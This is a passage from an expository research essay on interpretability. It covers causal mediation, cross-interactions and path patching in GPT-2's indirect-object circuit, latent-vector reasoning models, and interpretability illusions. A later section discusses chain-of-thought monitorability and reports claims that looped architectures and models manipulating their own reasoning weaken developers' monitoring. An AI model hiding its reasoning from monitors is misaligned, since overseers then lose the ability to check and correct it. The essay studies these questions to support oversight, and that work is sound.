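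L8H6 and L5H5 resemble the toy model that needs both copies. Restoring either head alone has almost no effect, because no name is repeated in the counterfactual prompt and the rest of the circuit gets little useful input. On the clean prompt, these two heads have the largest total indirect effects of all the heads.

These are averages, and individual prompts differ widely. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect across prompt pairs was larger than the average effect. The averages are precise because there were 1,000 pairs, but they don't reliably indicate what a head did on a particular sentence.

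### Removing several parts at once

Effects measured one at a time may not add up when we remove several components together. Let Y(∅) be the output of the clean run, Y(A) the output after we remove component A, and Y(A, B) the output after we remove both A and B. Removing a component here means giving it its counterfactual value. The combined effect is then

Y(∅) − Y(A, B) = total indirect effect of A + total indirect effect of B + xINT(A, B),

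where

xINT(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(∅).

The last term is the cross-interaction. It measures how much more A matters once B is gone, which equals how much more B matters once A is gone. For the toy model in which either copy is enough, it is 1 + 1 − 0 − 1 = +1. For the model that needs both, it is 0 + 0 − 0 − 1 = −1. The ordinary interaction has the opposite signs, so anyone reporting a result should state which of the two they mean.

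For a larger set C, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

Y(∅) − Y(C) = Σ total indirect effects + Σ cross-interactions,

where the second sum has one term for every subset of two or more components. With three components, there are three pairs and one triple. The term for the triple is whatever the single effects and the pairs leave unexplained.

Cross-interactions can be larger than the effects people usually measure. Removing the circuit's 26 heads lowered the right name's lead by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the lead by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but lowered it by 1.08 when the circuit was removed, so the cross-interaction between the two groups was −2.52. Removing all the heads did less damage than removing only the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so the result wasn't due to a few unusual sentences.

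A negative interaction does not reliably identify a backup head. Four of the eight backup heads behave like name movers, and all four have negative interactions, but three of them contribute about the same amount whether or not the name movers are present. Wang, Variengien and colleagues replaced outputs with averages and measured each head's direct effect, so the two studies do not test quite the same thing. Another backup head, L10H2, has an interaction of only −0.07, but its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are absent.

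A head with a near-zero interaction can also depend on other parts of the model. The interaction compares a head with everything else at once, so dependences on different parts can cancel out. For example, L11H2 has an interaction of only 0.002. It normally lowers the right name's lead by 0.36, but without the name movers it raises the lead by 0.24.

L10H7 changed the most when the researchers removed the name movers, with its effect going from −1.25 to +0.27. Much of what looks like backup in this circuit may therefore be heads that stop suppressing the answer. McGrath and colleagues had seen something similar in layers that suppress the leading answer. A negative interaction for "spider" would thus be weak evidence that the model holds a second copy of "spider".

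### Should researchers remove interactions or report them?

The simplest way to describe a component independently of the rest of the model is to exclude interactions and report only pure indirect effects. On the indirect-object task, however, this would hide most of the heads that detect that "John" occurs twice. All nine of these heads rank in the top 26 by total indirect effect, but only one does by pure indirect effect.

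Another option is to choose prompts so similar that the interaction nearly disappears, as it did for Vig and colleagues, who assumed there was none. This has the same drawback. When the counterfactual prompt only swaps the two names, a name is still repeated, and L5H5 drops from second place to outside the top 26.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that researchers should report interactions as findings, as epidemiologists often do. In a study of Finnish patients with stomach complaints, alcohol was associated with more infections by the bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and fewer in older people, so a single average would have been misleading. Reporting interactions seems better for unwritten steps too. If "spider" produces 8 only when the model is also looking up legs, that dependence is part of how the model reached 8, and subtracting the interaction would make the explanation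 worse.

Reporting one interaction per component doesn't show which other components it depends on. Finding those requires a search over sets of components. Wang, Variengien and colleagues used such a search to test whether a circuit was complete. They removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then checked whether the two still performed alike. A complete circuit should pass for every set, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so they tested only a sample. Removing random sets or whole groups of similar heads produced only small gaps in performance between the circuit and the model. A greedy search, which built each set one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found gaps of up to 87% of the model's original performance. These sets mixed heads with different roles, and the researchers usually could not explain them.

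Testing only pairs would take far less computation, since 26 heads form 325 pairs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested pairs and found a new case of partial backup in the circuit that completes years. Removing one block of neurons lowered the model's score by 0.374 and removing another lowered it by 0.517, but removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Pairwise tests can still miss backup. If any one of three copies of "spider" is enough, removing one or two changes nothing, so every pairwise cross-interaction is zero.

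Restoring finds all three copies at once, because each can produce the answer by itself. This is the best argument for patching in both directions, which Mueller also recommends. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turned the idea into a method that needs no search over subsets. They look for important connections between components by removing and by restoring, and sort them into three types:

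- Connections that only removal finds are AND connections.
- Connections that only restoring finds are OR connections.
- Connections that both find are ADDER connections, whose effects add up.

In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, OR connections into a component came almost exclusively from heads with the same function, while AND connections usually came from heads with different functions, all of which had to be present. The circuits found by combining both directions also varied less between search runs.

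The labels depend on the threshold researchers set for an important connection. If removal produces a much longer list than restoring, some ADDER connections will be labelled AND, so Chen and colleagues kept the two lists about equally long. Three types may also be too few. The positive interactions of L5H5 and the negative name mover L10H7 both suggest an AND relationship, but their cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads have opposite signs. L5H5 matters less once an S-inhibition head is gone, as AND predicts, while part of what the S-inhibition heads normally do is sustain the harm L10H7 causes.

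 Without L8H6, that harm falls by half, from 1.25 to 0.62.

### From attention heads to a reasoning step

Almost all of these measurements concern attention heads, while "spider" is a concept. The four-run formula and the expansion for sets still apply, because they hold for any mediators we can set, including the strengths of concept directions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the curvature formula for heads and blocks of neurons, but the proof needs only that the mediator and its bypass add up in the residual stream. That is also true if we patch a concept's part of the activations at one layer and leave the remainder alone. However, we can't infer the size of the interaction for "spider" in a current model from an interaction of −2.281 for a head in GPT-2.

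Two papers give more direct evidence that models store concepts redundantly. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports a test on the same indirect-object task in GPT-2, using directions that each respond to a particular name. When that name was the answer, removing its direction lowered the name's lead by an average of 0.67, but removing fifteen directions at once still left the model correct on 98% of prompts. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a single direction changed the language a model wrote in, but removing it did not fully suppress that language, particularly for Spanish.

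*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) recommends removing a concept's direction everywhere instead of disabling single units, because training spreads each concept over many units. The swaps in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* are similar, but their results can't show which copies of a concept the model used.

It is less clear whether models also rebuild a concept after someone removes it, a question McGrath and colleagues left open. Anthropic's clamp experiment suggests that models can, since later layers seem to have reconstructed the changed concept in J-space.

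So to make a claim about one step, we should patch in both directions. Suppose restoring "spider" at the word "is" raises the score for 8 over 6 by 5, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.5. The step can produce the answer, but something else nearly makes up for its absence. We should next test for a second copy of "spider", perhaps at "webs".

If removing the copy at "webs" also lowers the answer's score by 0.5, but removing both copies lowers it by 6, the cross-interaction is +5. The answer then passed through "spider", even though it hardly depended on either copy alone. If removing both lowers the score by only 1, something other than these two copies is preserving the answer. It could be a third copy, a memorised link between webs and 8, or a component that suppressed the answer until the copies were removed. In that case, we couldn't yet say that this answer needed the inference.

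The cross-interaction can also be negative. If removing either copy alone causes a drop of 6, and removing both also causes a drop of 6, the cross-interaction is −6. Neither copy can then replace the other. The model may need both together, or it may compute "spider" at "webs" and pass it on to "is". All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that supplies it with information had negative cross-interactions, so we can't tell from the sign alone whether two parts work side by side or one after the other.

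## Following a chain of several unwritten steps

To answer "What is twice the number of legs on the animal that spins webs?", a model could infer "spider", recall that spiders have 8 legs, and double that to get 16. If removing either "spider" or 8 from the model's internal computation changes the answer, then both steps matter. But the model might have gotten 8 directly from "webs" and "legs" and used "spider" elsewhere. To show that it used "spider" to get 8, we have to measure whether changing "spider" changes the 8, and through it the answer.

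Let M be the animal and N the number of legs. The counterfactual prompt asks about the animal that makes honey, so its answer is 12, and Y is the score for "16" minus the score for "12". The change of prompt can affect Y along four routes:

- prompt → M → N → answer
- prompt → M → answer
- prompt → N → answer
- prompt → answer

A path-specific effect is the effect carried along one chosen route. For the first route in the list, it is

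Y(a', M(a'), N(a', M(a))) − Y(a').

The answer depends directly on the three items in the outer brackets, which are the prompt, the animal and the number of legs. N(a', M(a)) is the number of legs the model would compute on the honey prompt if "spider" replaced "bee" in that computation only. We compute the answer with this number and leave everything else as it was on the honey prompt.

Two toy models show why separate tests of M and N can't replace this. Let P stand for the prompt, and let P, M and N each be 0 on the honey prompt and 1 on the spider prompt. In both models, Y = 4N + 2M + P, so the total effect is 7. The first model copies N from M, and the second copies it from P.

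| | N comes from M | N comes from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of restoring M | 6 | 2 |
| Effect of restoring N | 4 | 4 |
| Effect along prompt → M → N → answer | 4 | 0 |

Both steps affect the answer in both models, but they form a chain only in the first. Even showing that M affects N and that N affects the answer doesn't prove there is a chain. "Spider" might alter the activation that holds the number of legs in a way that later layers ignore, in which case M would not affect the answer through N.

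### The recanting witness

The formula gives M two values at once, with the number of legs responding to "spider" and the answer responding directly to "bee". In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (2005), Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl called a variable that must take one value on the chosen route and a different value on another a recanting witness. The smallest graph with this problem has three arrows after the prompt: M → N, N → Y and M → Y. The paper proves that when a route has a recanting witness, even experiments on the variables can't in general determine the effect along that route.

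Pearl's example of a drug that causes headaches can illustrate the problem. The headaches lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease. Suppose the headaches also make patients lose sleep, which affects the disease too. To isolate the effect through aspirin, we would need a patient who has a headache when deciding whether to take aspirin but not at bedtime. We don't need such a patient to study the combined effect through aspirin and sleep, because then the patient has a headache at both times.

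In a transformer, the residual stream creates this situation almost everywhere. If layer 10 writes "spider", layer 11 can use it to look up the number of legs, and layer 30 can still read "spider" directly. The result of nearly any early step can therefore reach later layers both through the next step and around it. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, each with an attention block and a block of neurons. At a single token position, a signal can go through or around each of these 24 blocks, so there are 2²⁴ possible routes, about 16.8 million.

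### Sending different values along different edges

With a network, we can get around the recanting witness by using more than one run:

1. Run the spider prompt and record M.
2. Run the honey prompt with M set to its recorded value, and record the N that results.
3. Run the honey prompt again, leave M alone, and set N to the value from step 2.

In the third run, the edge from M to N carries "spider", and the edge from M to the answer carries "bee". The path-specific effect is the score in this run minus the score in an ordinary honey run. This technique is called path patching. We can also start from the clean prompt and remove the route instead of restoring it, which gives a different number if the route interacts with the rest of the model.

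Wang, Variengien and colleagues used path patching to find GPT-2's indirect-object circuit. They first looked for heads that affected the output directly and found the name movers. Then they looked for heads that affected the name movers and found the S-inhibition heads. In the run that measured a connection between two heads, they froze the other attention heads at their original values so that the effect could not travel through them.

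The method requires several runs for every route and pair of prompts, so testing millions of routes this way is infeasible. Working backwards from the output makes the search manageable, but it can miss components that matter only in combination.

The results also depend on which parts of the model we draw as nodes. Wang, Variengien and colleagues did not freeze the blocks of neurons, so a "direct" connection between two heads could include whatever those blocks computed in between. If a block turned "spider" into 8, a graph of heads alone would omit that step and show only an arrow between two heads.

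N must also be narrow enough to exclude M. If N is the whole residual stream at layer 20, the vector in step 2 contains the number of legs but probably still contains "spider" too. Step 3 then puts both into the honey run, and "spider" reaches the answer along the route we meant to exclude. We can avoid this by patching only the part of the activation that represents the number, provided we have found the right part.

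Even a perfect patch creates an unnatural state, here one that represents a bee with eight legs, so we should check that the model gives the specific answer the chain predicts, 16.

### Attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses

Path patching tests a route that someone has already proposed. To find candidate routes, Anthropic's researchers developed attribution graphs, which they described in *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (both 2025). They trained a substitute for the model's blocks of neurons. The substitute has a much larger set of units, called features. Only a few features are active at once, and many respond to something recognisable, such as Texas.

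For each prompt, the researchers freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream at their values from the original run. This makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear, so every arrow in the graph has a definite weight. They keep the nodes and arrows that contribute most to the answer.

One graph showed how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas fed into features for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas towards Austin that didn't pass through Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones in the real model, it answered "Sacramento". This supports the step from the state to its capital, but it doesn't measure how much of the original answer came through the shortcut.

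The substitute is also inaccurate. The largest version built for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. To make each graph match the original run exactly, the researchers add error nodes that supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. No arrows lead into an error node, so if part of the input to "Texas" comes from one, the graph can't show whether that part began with "Dallas". Because the method freezes attention, the graph also doesn't explain why the model moved information from one token to another.

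Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A route in an attribution graph is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about the original model that can be tested by changing that model's activations.

### 21, 42, 49

Arithmetic makes a longer chain easier to check, because each intermediate result has a known value. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes the problem (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, which Claude Opus 4.5 answers without writing any working. The textbook method has three steps:

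4 + 17 = 21
21 × 2 = 42
42 + 7 = 49

In the J-lens readout, 21, 42 and 49 appear in that order from shallower to deeper layers, and patching confirmed the order. The patching matters because readouts alone are an unreliable guide to order. In Llama 3 8B, the answer to a four-hop question was sometimes readable before the first intermediate fact. The J-lens also might not capture the numbers that a model computes with, since Anthropic's J-lens swaps of number words had all failed.

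The order rules out the possibility that the model recalls 49 first and fills in the other numbers afterwards, but the model could still do the sum in other ways. It could double 4 and 17 separately and add 8 and 34 to get 42, while also computing 21 without using it. Or it could use 21 twice, once to compute 42 and once in a rough estimate of the final answer. The second possibility is realistic, since *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel routes, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit.

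A path-specific test could distinguish these accounts. Suppose we replace 21 with 30 before the layers that compute 42. If the model follows the textbook chain, 42 should become 60 and the answer should become 67. If the model doubled 4 and 17 separately, 42 should not change. We can then repeat the edit while holding 42 fixed. If the answer stays at 49, the effect of 21 went through 42, but if it still moves towards 67, some of the effect took another path. We have to fix every copy of 42, or the chain could continue through a copy we missed.

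### Models that pass vectors from step to step

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that in a standard transformer, long serial reasoning must pass through the chain of thought, where people can read it. Models that feed vectors back in place of words avoid this constraint.

The best-studied designs are Coconut and CODI. In Coconut, the model takes the final-layer vector from one position and uses it as the input at the next, instead of converting it into a word. Training starts with written reasoning and replaces one written step at a time with a vector, until no written steps remain. CODI trains a single model to solve problems both with written steps and with a short series of vectors, and to reach a similar internal state just before the answer in both cases. It passes each vector through a small additional network before feeding it back.

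The experiments below mostly used six such vectors, called latent vectors. They are convenient mediators because each has a known position and the model computes them in a fixed order. But attention lets each latent vector, and the answer, depend directly on the prompt and all earlier vectors. The second vector may pass information to the sixth directly or through those in between, so recanting witnesses are common here too.

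The latent vectors may also contribute very little to the answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, stopped the latent reasoning early in small Coconut and CODI models and made them answer. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models rarely needed any of their latent vectors to give the same answer they would have given with all six. Models that reasoned in text needed between 47% and 98% of their steps. Earlier work had suggested that Coconut uses its latent vectors to search many lines of reasoning in parallel on these puzzles, but such a search seems unlikely to be essential if the model does as well without the vectors.

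Much of the apparent benefit came from training, because the models that reason in vectors had learned from worked solutions and the models they were compared with had not. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, removed this difference by training one model to answer directly, with written steps or with latent vectors. Latent reasoning raised its accuracy from about 37% to 42% on a set of school mathematics problems and from 68% to 83% on an easier set, but made no difference on common-sense questions. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the same control to the logic puzzles, the advantage of latent reasoning over answering directly almost disappeared.

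In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found a similarly small dependence in Coconut-style models. Removing all the latent vectors changed only 10.7% of answers. Transplanting the whole series from one problem into another changed 2.5%, whereas transplanting a written chain of thought changed 95%. They see the latent transplant as evidence of a transferable plan because the model moved towards the donor problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, but this seems like weak support when so few answers changed. They changed more answers (21.5% and 24.1%) by nudging a single early vector in a direction chosen to favour the correct answer. Because the nudge was designed to have an effect, this shows that the vectors can influence the answer, but not how much the model relies on them without it.

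### Two intermediate values in six vectors

Cywinski and colleagues looked inside their model, a version of Llama with 1 billion parameters, on problems where latent vectors do help. In one problem, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 additional people. The solution has three steps:

3 + 5 = 8
8 × 2 = 16
8 + 16 = 24

The logit lens showed the first intermediate value, 8, in the third latent vector and the second, 16, in the fifth. The same pattern held across 1,000 problems built from 20 templates. Both values had high probabilities even on problems the model got wrong.

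To find out whether the model used these values, the researchers replaced each vector with an average from other problems. Accuracy did not change if those problems had the same intermediate values, but it fell notably if they had different values and the replaced vector was the third or fifth. When the researchers put specific new values into the fifth vector, the model gave the matching new answer much more often than after a random replacement, though still not very often.

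In another test, the researchers used averaging to remove the numbers from the prompt, and the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring the latent vectors brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared with a baseline of 55%. Vectors averaged from other problems with the same intermediate values worked equally well, which suggests that the recovery came mostly from those values. The researchers also found that the model had already partly computed the intermediate values and the answer while processing the prompt, so the remaining gap probably reflects information it normally takes from there.

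These tests show that both values affect the answer, but not that the model computed 16 from the 8 in its third vector. The recruitment problem even has a recanting witness built into it, since 8 goes into the second step and also directly into the third. Its arithmetic suggests a neat test. If we change 8 to 10, the answer depends on which route carries the change:

| Route that carries the change from 8 to 10 | Calculation | Answer |
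|---|---|---|
| Through the second step only | 8 + 20 | 28 |
| Directly to the third step only | 10 + 16 | 26 |
| Both | 10 + 20 | 30 |

The researchers' edits to the fifth vector test the part of the chain from the second value to the answer. Editing the third vector and scoring the answers against this table would test the earlier part.

### Does each step lead to the next?

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, studied the connections between latent vectors directly. They set one vector to zero, let the model recompute everything after it, and measured how often the final answer changed. On school mathematics problems, several models changed 10–20% of their answers or more, depending on the vector. On common-sense questions, the figure was mostly below 10%. Stronger models changed fewer answers on both types of question.

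They then set vector t to zero and made the model answer early, at a later vector s. They measured the influence of t on s as the average change this caused in the model's predictions for the correct answer. When a model reasoned in text, each step mostly influenced the next. With latent vectors, the strongest influence often skipped steps, and in Coconut it often went from an early vector straight to the last one.

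The strong link between vectors 1 and 6 is a total effect, not a path-specific one. It includes any influence that travels through vectors 2 to 5, because the model recomputes those vectors after the edit, so the vectors could still form a chain. The result is some evidence against a chain, though, since an influence that faded along one would be strongest at the next step. To show that the effect bypasses vectors 2 to 5, we would have to hold them at their original values and repeat the edit. The edit also replaces a vector with zeros, which may be unlike anything the model normally produces.

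Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, found clearer evidence of separate routes. They trained a three-layer CODI model on puzzles in which each new state is the previous state times the next input, plus 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50. With inputs 3, 4 and 5, the states are 3, then 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, then 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which leaves 16.

On two-step puzzles like this one, the intermediate state was readable at all six latent vectors. The researchers then gave the model a wrong second input and restored activations from the correct run. Restoring them at the marker that opens the latent reasoning recovered all the correct answers, and restoring them at the first latent vector recovered about 80%. Restoring them at the later latent vectors had no effect, even though the intermediate state was readable there.

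When the last input was wrong, restoring any of the latent vectors did nothing, but restoring the position where the model produces its answer could recover the correct answer in every case. The last input therefore reached that position almost directly, and the model combined it with the intermediate state there. The model did perform a two-step computation, but it needed far fewer than six latent vectors to do so.

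With three steps, the model formed both intermediate states. With four or more, usually only the last one or two were readable. Liang and Pan attribute this to a shortcut in the arithmetic. Multiplying by 10, adding 1 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 turns both 3 and 8 into 31, so later results don't depend on which of the two came before. Several such steps can erase most of the early history, so a model can often get the answer from the last few inputs. When the divisor is prime, two states never merge this way unless the multiplier is a multiple of the divisor. With prime divisors, the model's accuracy fell and its intermediate states were no longer readable.

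A readout can miss a state that the model stores in an unfamiliar form, so failing to find the early states doesn't prove that the model never computed them. Still, a correct answer to a seven-step puzzle is poor evidence that the model took seven unwritten steps.

### Recovering a whole chain

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to recover complete solutions from latent vectors on school mathematics problems, where the models did need some of their vectors. For each vector, they took the ten words or numbers that the final layer scored highest. They then searched backwards from the answer, checking whether the inputs to each step of a known solution appeared before that step's result. One problem asks how long someone spends on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. In a Coconut model, the search found 30, then 40, then 70.

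When a model answered correctly, the search recovered a full known solution up to 65–93% of the time, depending on the model. It succeeded less often when the answer was wrong. With ten candidates at every position, some solutions could match by chance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched for solutions from unrelated problems as a baseline.

Someone monitoring a model would not have the solution in advance. For this case, the researchers generated candidate steps from the vectors and checked them by changing the prompt. If a vector holds 10 × 3 = 30, changing the 3 in the prompt to a 4 should change the 30 to 40. They found a verified chain for most correct answers but only a minority of incorrect ones. A monitor could therefore treat a missing chain as a warning sign, but the method would usually not reveal the steps behind an incorrect answer.

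This check changes the prompt and reads the vectors, so it tests whether their contents change with the calculation. They could do so even if the model took its answer from elsewhere, as Liang and Pan's later vectors show. To establish that the model uses the vectors to reach its answer, we would also have to change the 30 inside the vector and see whether the 70 and the final answer change accordingly.

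All these models are small or lightly trained by current standards. Coconut and CODI also learn from written solutions, which Cywinski and colleagues think may make their vectors more likely to follow the steps a person would write. A model that learned to reason in vectors through reinforcement learning alone might use steps that are hard to translate into words.

### Recurrent depth in Astra

The question became more pressing in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved GPT-6 Astra's performance would also make the model reveal less of its thinking. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, describes the technique as recurrent depth, or a looped transformer, used in part of the model's architecture.

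A looped transformer sends its activations through some of its layers more than once before it produces a token. If a model has 60 layers and runs 20 of them three times, a signal passes through 100 layers per token, which allows a longer unwritten chain. Unlike Coconut, such a model can still write an ordinary chain of thought between passes. To trace a step through the loop, we would have to treat each pass as a separate set of nodes, because the same layer might infer "spider" on the first pass and retrieve its number of legs on the second.

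OpenAI has publicly confirmed less than the press has reported. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers said that the company had limited its use of looped transformers to keep the model's reasoning legible, which implies that Astra uses them to some extent. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on X that the depth of computation in its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reports that OpenAI disputes The Information's account. The company told her that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was unintentional. On 5 December, draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

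The effect of any loop on Astra's reasoning is also uncertain. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) confirms that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is shrinking, but gives three other causes. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and communication that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them much smarter without written reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues found that architecture can matter too. Several of the experts Kahn quotes worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might adopt the technique and take it further.

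Google DeepMind researchers proposed opaque serial depth as a proxy for how much serial reasoning a model can do without writing it down. Redwood Research wants companies to report this figure for all their near-frontier models and have third parties verify it. Outsiders could then better judge the maximum length of a model's unwritten chains, but researchers would still need access to the activations to find out which steps a chain contained.

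## Why the same measurements can fit several accounts

Researchers with full access to a model's activations can still disagree about which reasoning steps the model took. They can measure an activation's effect precisely without knowing whether that activation represents the model's inference that the animal is a spider.

A causal quantity is identified if the available observations and experiments fix a single value for it. Four runs are enough to identify the indirect effect of an activation for one pair of prompts, but not the model's reasoning step, because several accounts of what the model did may predict the same four results.

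### Patches that wake a dormant route

Distributed alignment search looks for directions in a model's activations that change the answer as a hypothesis predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that the search can succeed with a direction the model doesn't normally use. If h is the activation in the run we are changing, h' is the activation on the other prompt, and v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

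h_patched = h + (v·h' − v·h) v.

Patching along a direction v changes the answer only if the two prompts differ along v and later layers respond to changes along v. A direction can meet both conditions by combining two unrelated parts. One part is disconnected: it differs between the prompts but has no effect on later layers. The other is dormant: it has the same value on both prompts, but later layers would respond if it changed. Patching along either part alone doesn't change the output. Patching along their sum shifts both parts by an amount that depends on the difference in the disconnected part, and the shift in the dormant part changes the output.

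Makelov and colleagues built a toy network with one input x, three hidden units and one output. The hidden units take the values (x, 0, x). The output is 0 times the first unit plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which equals x. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the input to the output. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in the value from a run on 5 along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. This is the output for an input of 5, so the patch seems to have replaced the input, even though the third unit still holds 1.

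They found the same effect in GPT-2's indirect-object task, where they looked for the signal that tells the name mover heads whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier work had found that the block of neurons in layer 8 contributed very little to this task. The search found a direction there anyway, and another in the residual stream just after that layer:

| What they patched | Average fall in the right name's lead |
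|---|---|
| Direction found in the block of neurons | 46.7% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% |
| The whole block of neurons | −8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| Its connected part only | 127.5% |
| The whole residual stream at that position | 123.6% |

If the correct name's lead falls by more than 100%, the wrong name is ahead on average. The direction in the block of neurons loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and patching the whole block slightly helps the model. The direction in the residual stream passes these two checks.

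Blocks of neurons are especially prone to this problem. In this model, each block computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones.

The results would also fit a block of neurons that holds two real signals which normally cancel out, if the patch disturbs only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent, but they find it implausible because nearly every block between two communicating parts of a model would have to contain such a pair.

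### Is it an illusion?

Several developers of distributed alignment search disagreed with this interpretation. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) consider the results ordinary facts about how networks represent information. They applied the test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a connected part of (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that part alone raised the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejected the right direction.

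This counterexample depends on leaving the connected part at its original length. Makelov and colleagues stretch it to length 1 and patch along that direction. With this change, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. However, the illusory direction also passes, because this network's output responds to only one direction and the connected parts of both lie along it. The test therefore can't distinguish the third unit from the illusory direction in the toy network.

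Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in that example. If we rotate the coordinates of the hidden layer, the illusory direction takes over the role of the third unit. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the block of neurons with the residual stream that runs past it. The argument for calling the direction illusory is stronger there, but it depends on treating those parts of the model as meaningful units.

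Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the direction in the block of neurons changed the model's choice of name in only about 4% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The lead can fall by a large fraction while the probabilities barely change. For example, if the right name's probability drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, its lead on the logarithmic scale halves. Makelov and colleagues reply that several parts of a circuit often contribute to the same result, so three parts with effects of this size could together change the answer.

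This argument suggests how to test a proposed "spider" direction, though it doesn't settle which measure to use. We should repeat the patch without the disconnected part, patch the whole component, and check whether the parts of the model that supposedly use "spider" respond to that direction. J-lens directions should be less vulnerable to this problem, because the method derives them from effects on the final layer. They have no disconnected part with respect to the averaged Jacobian, though they might have one on a particular prompt.

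### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even without dormant routes, several explanations can pass the same test perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. One network computed XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

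The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues first found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still computed XOR perfectly when run alone. They then labeled each circuit's units as logical operations in all the ways consistent with the units' activations. This gave an average of about 536 labelings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for each one's intermediate variables. When tested with interchange interventions, 159 matches between variables and parts of the network scored perfectly, including matches for both algorithms. A perfect score therefore didn't show which algorithm the network used, or where in the network it was carried out.

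Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four functions. This gives some hope that language models have fewer competing explanations, since they have to use the same units for many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

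Some of these explanations may be compatible. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two conflicting explanations, but both can be true of a model that holds "spider" in two places. Their circuit test is also lenient, because it runs each circuit alone and doesn't check whether the discarded parts matter in the intact network. They suggest requiring a causal reason for leaving a part out.

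XOR is a particularly hard case because it has only four possible inputs, so researchers soon run out of new ones that might distinguish the explanations. Language models accept any text, so we can keep writing new inputs for them. For example, we could invent an animal, state in one sentence that it hums at dawn and in another that it has ten legs, and ask how many legs the animal that hums at dawn has. The model can't have memorised the answer, so if it outputs ten, it can combine two facts. It may still answer the spider question from memory.

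Méloux and colleagues also ask whether we need a unique explanation. If two accounts predict the model's behaviour equally well and allow the same control over it, a developer may not care which is right. The difference should still matter to an overseer if the accounts make different predictions about untested situations.

### A map that can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search only lets researchers rotate an activation before they exchange some of its coordinates. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) dropped this restriction and allowed any reversible map of the activation, so that researchers can exchange part of the mapped version and convert the result back.

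They proved that some such map will match any algorithm that solves a task to any network that solves it, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

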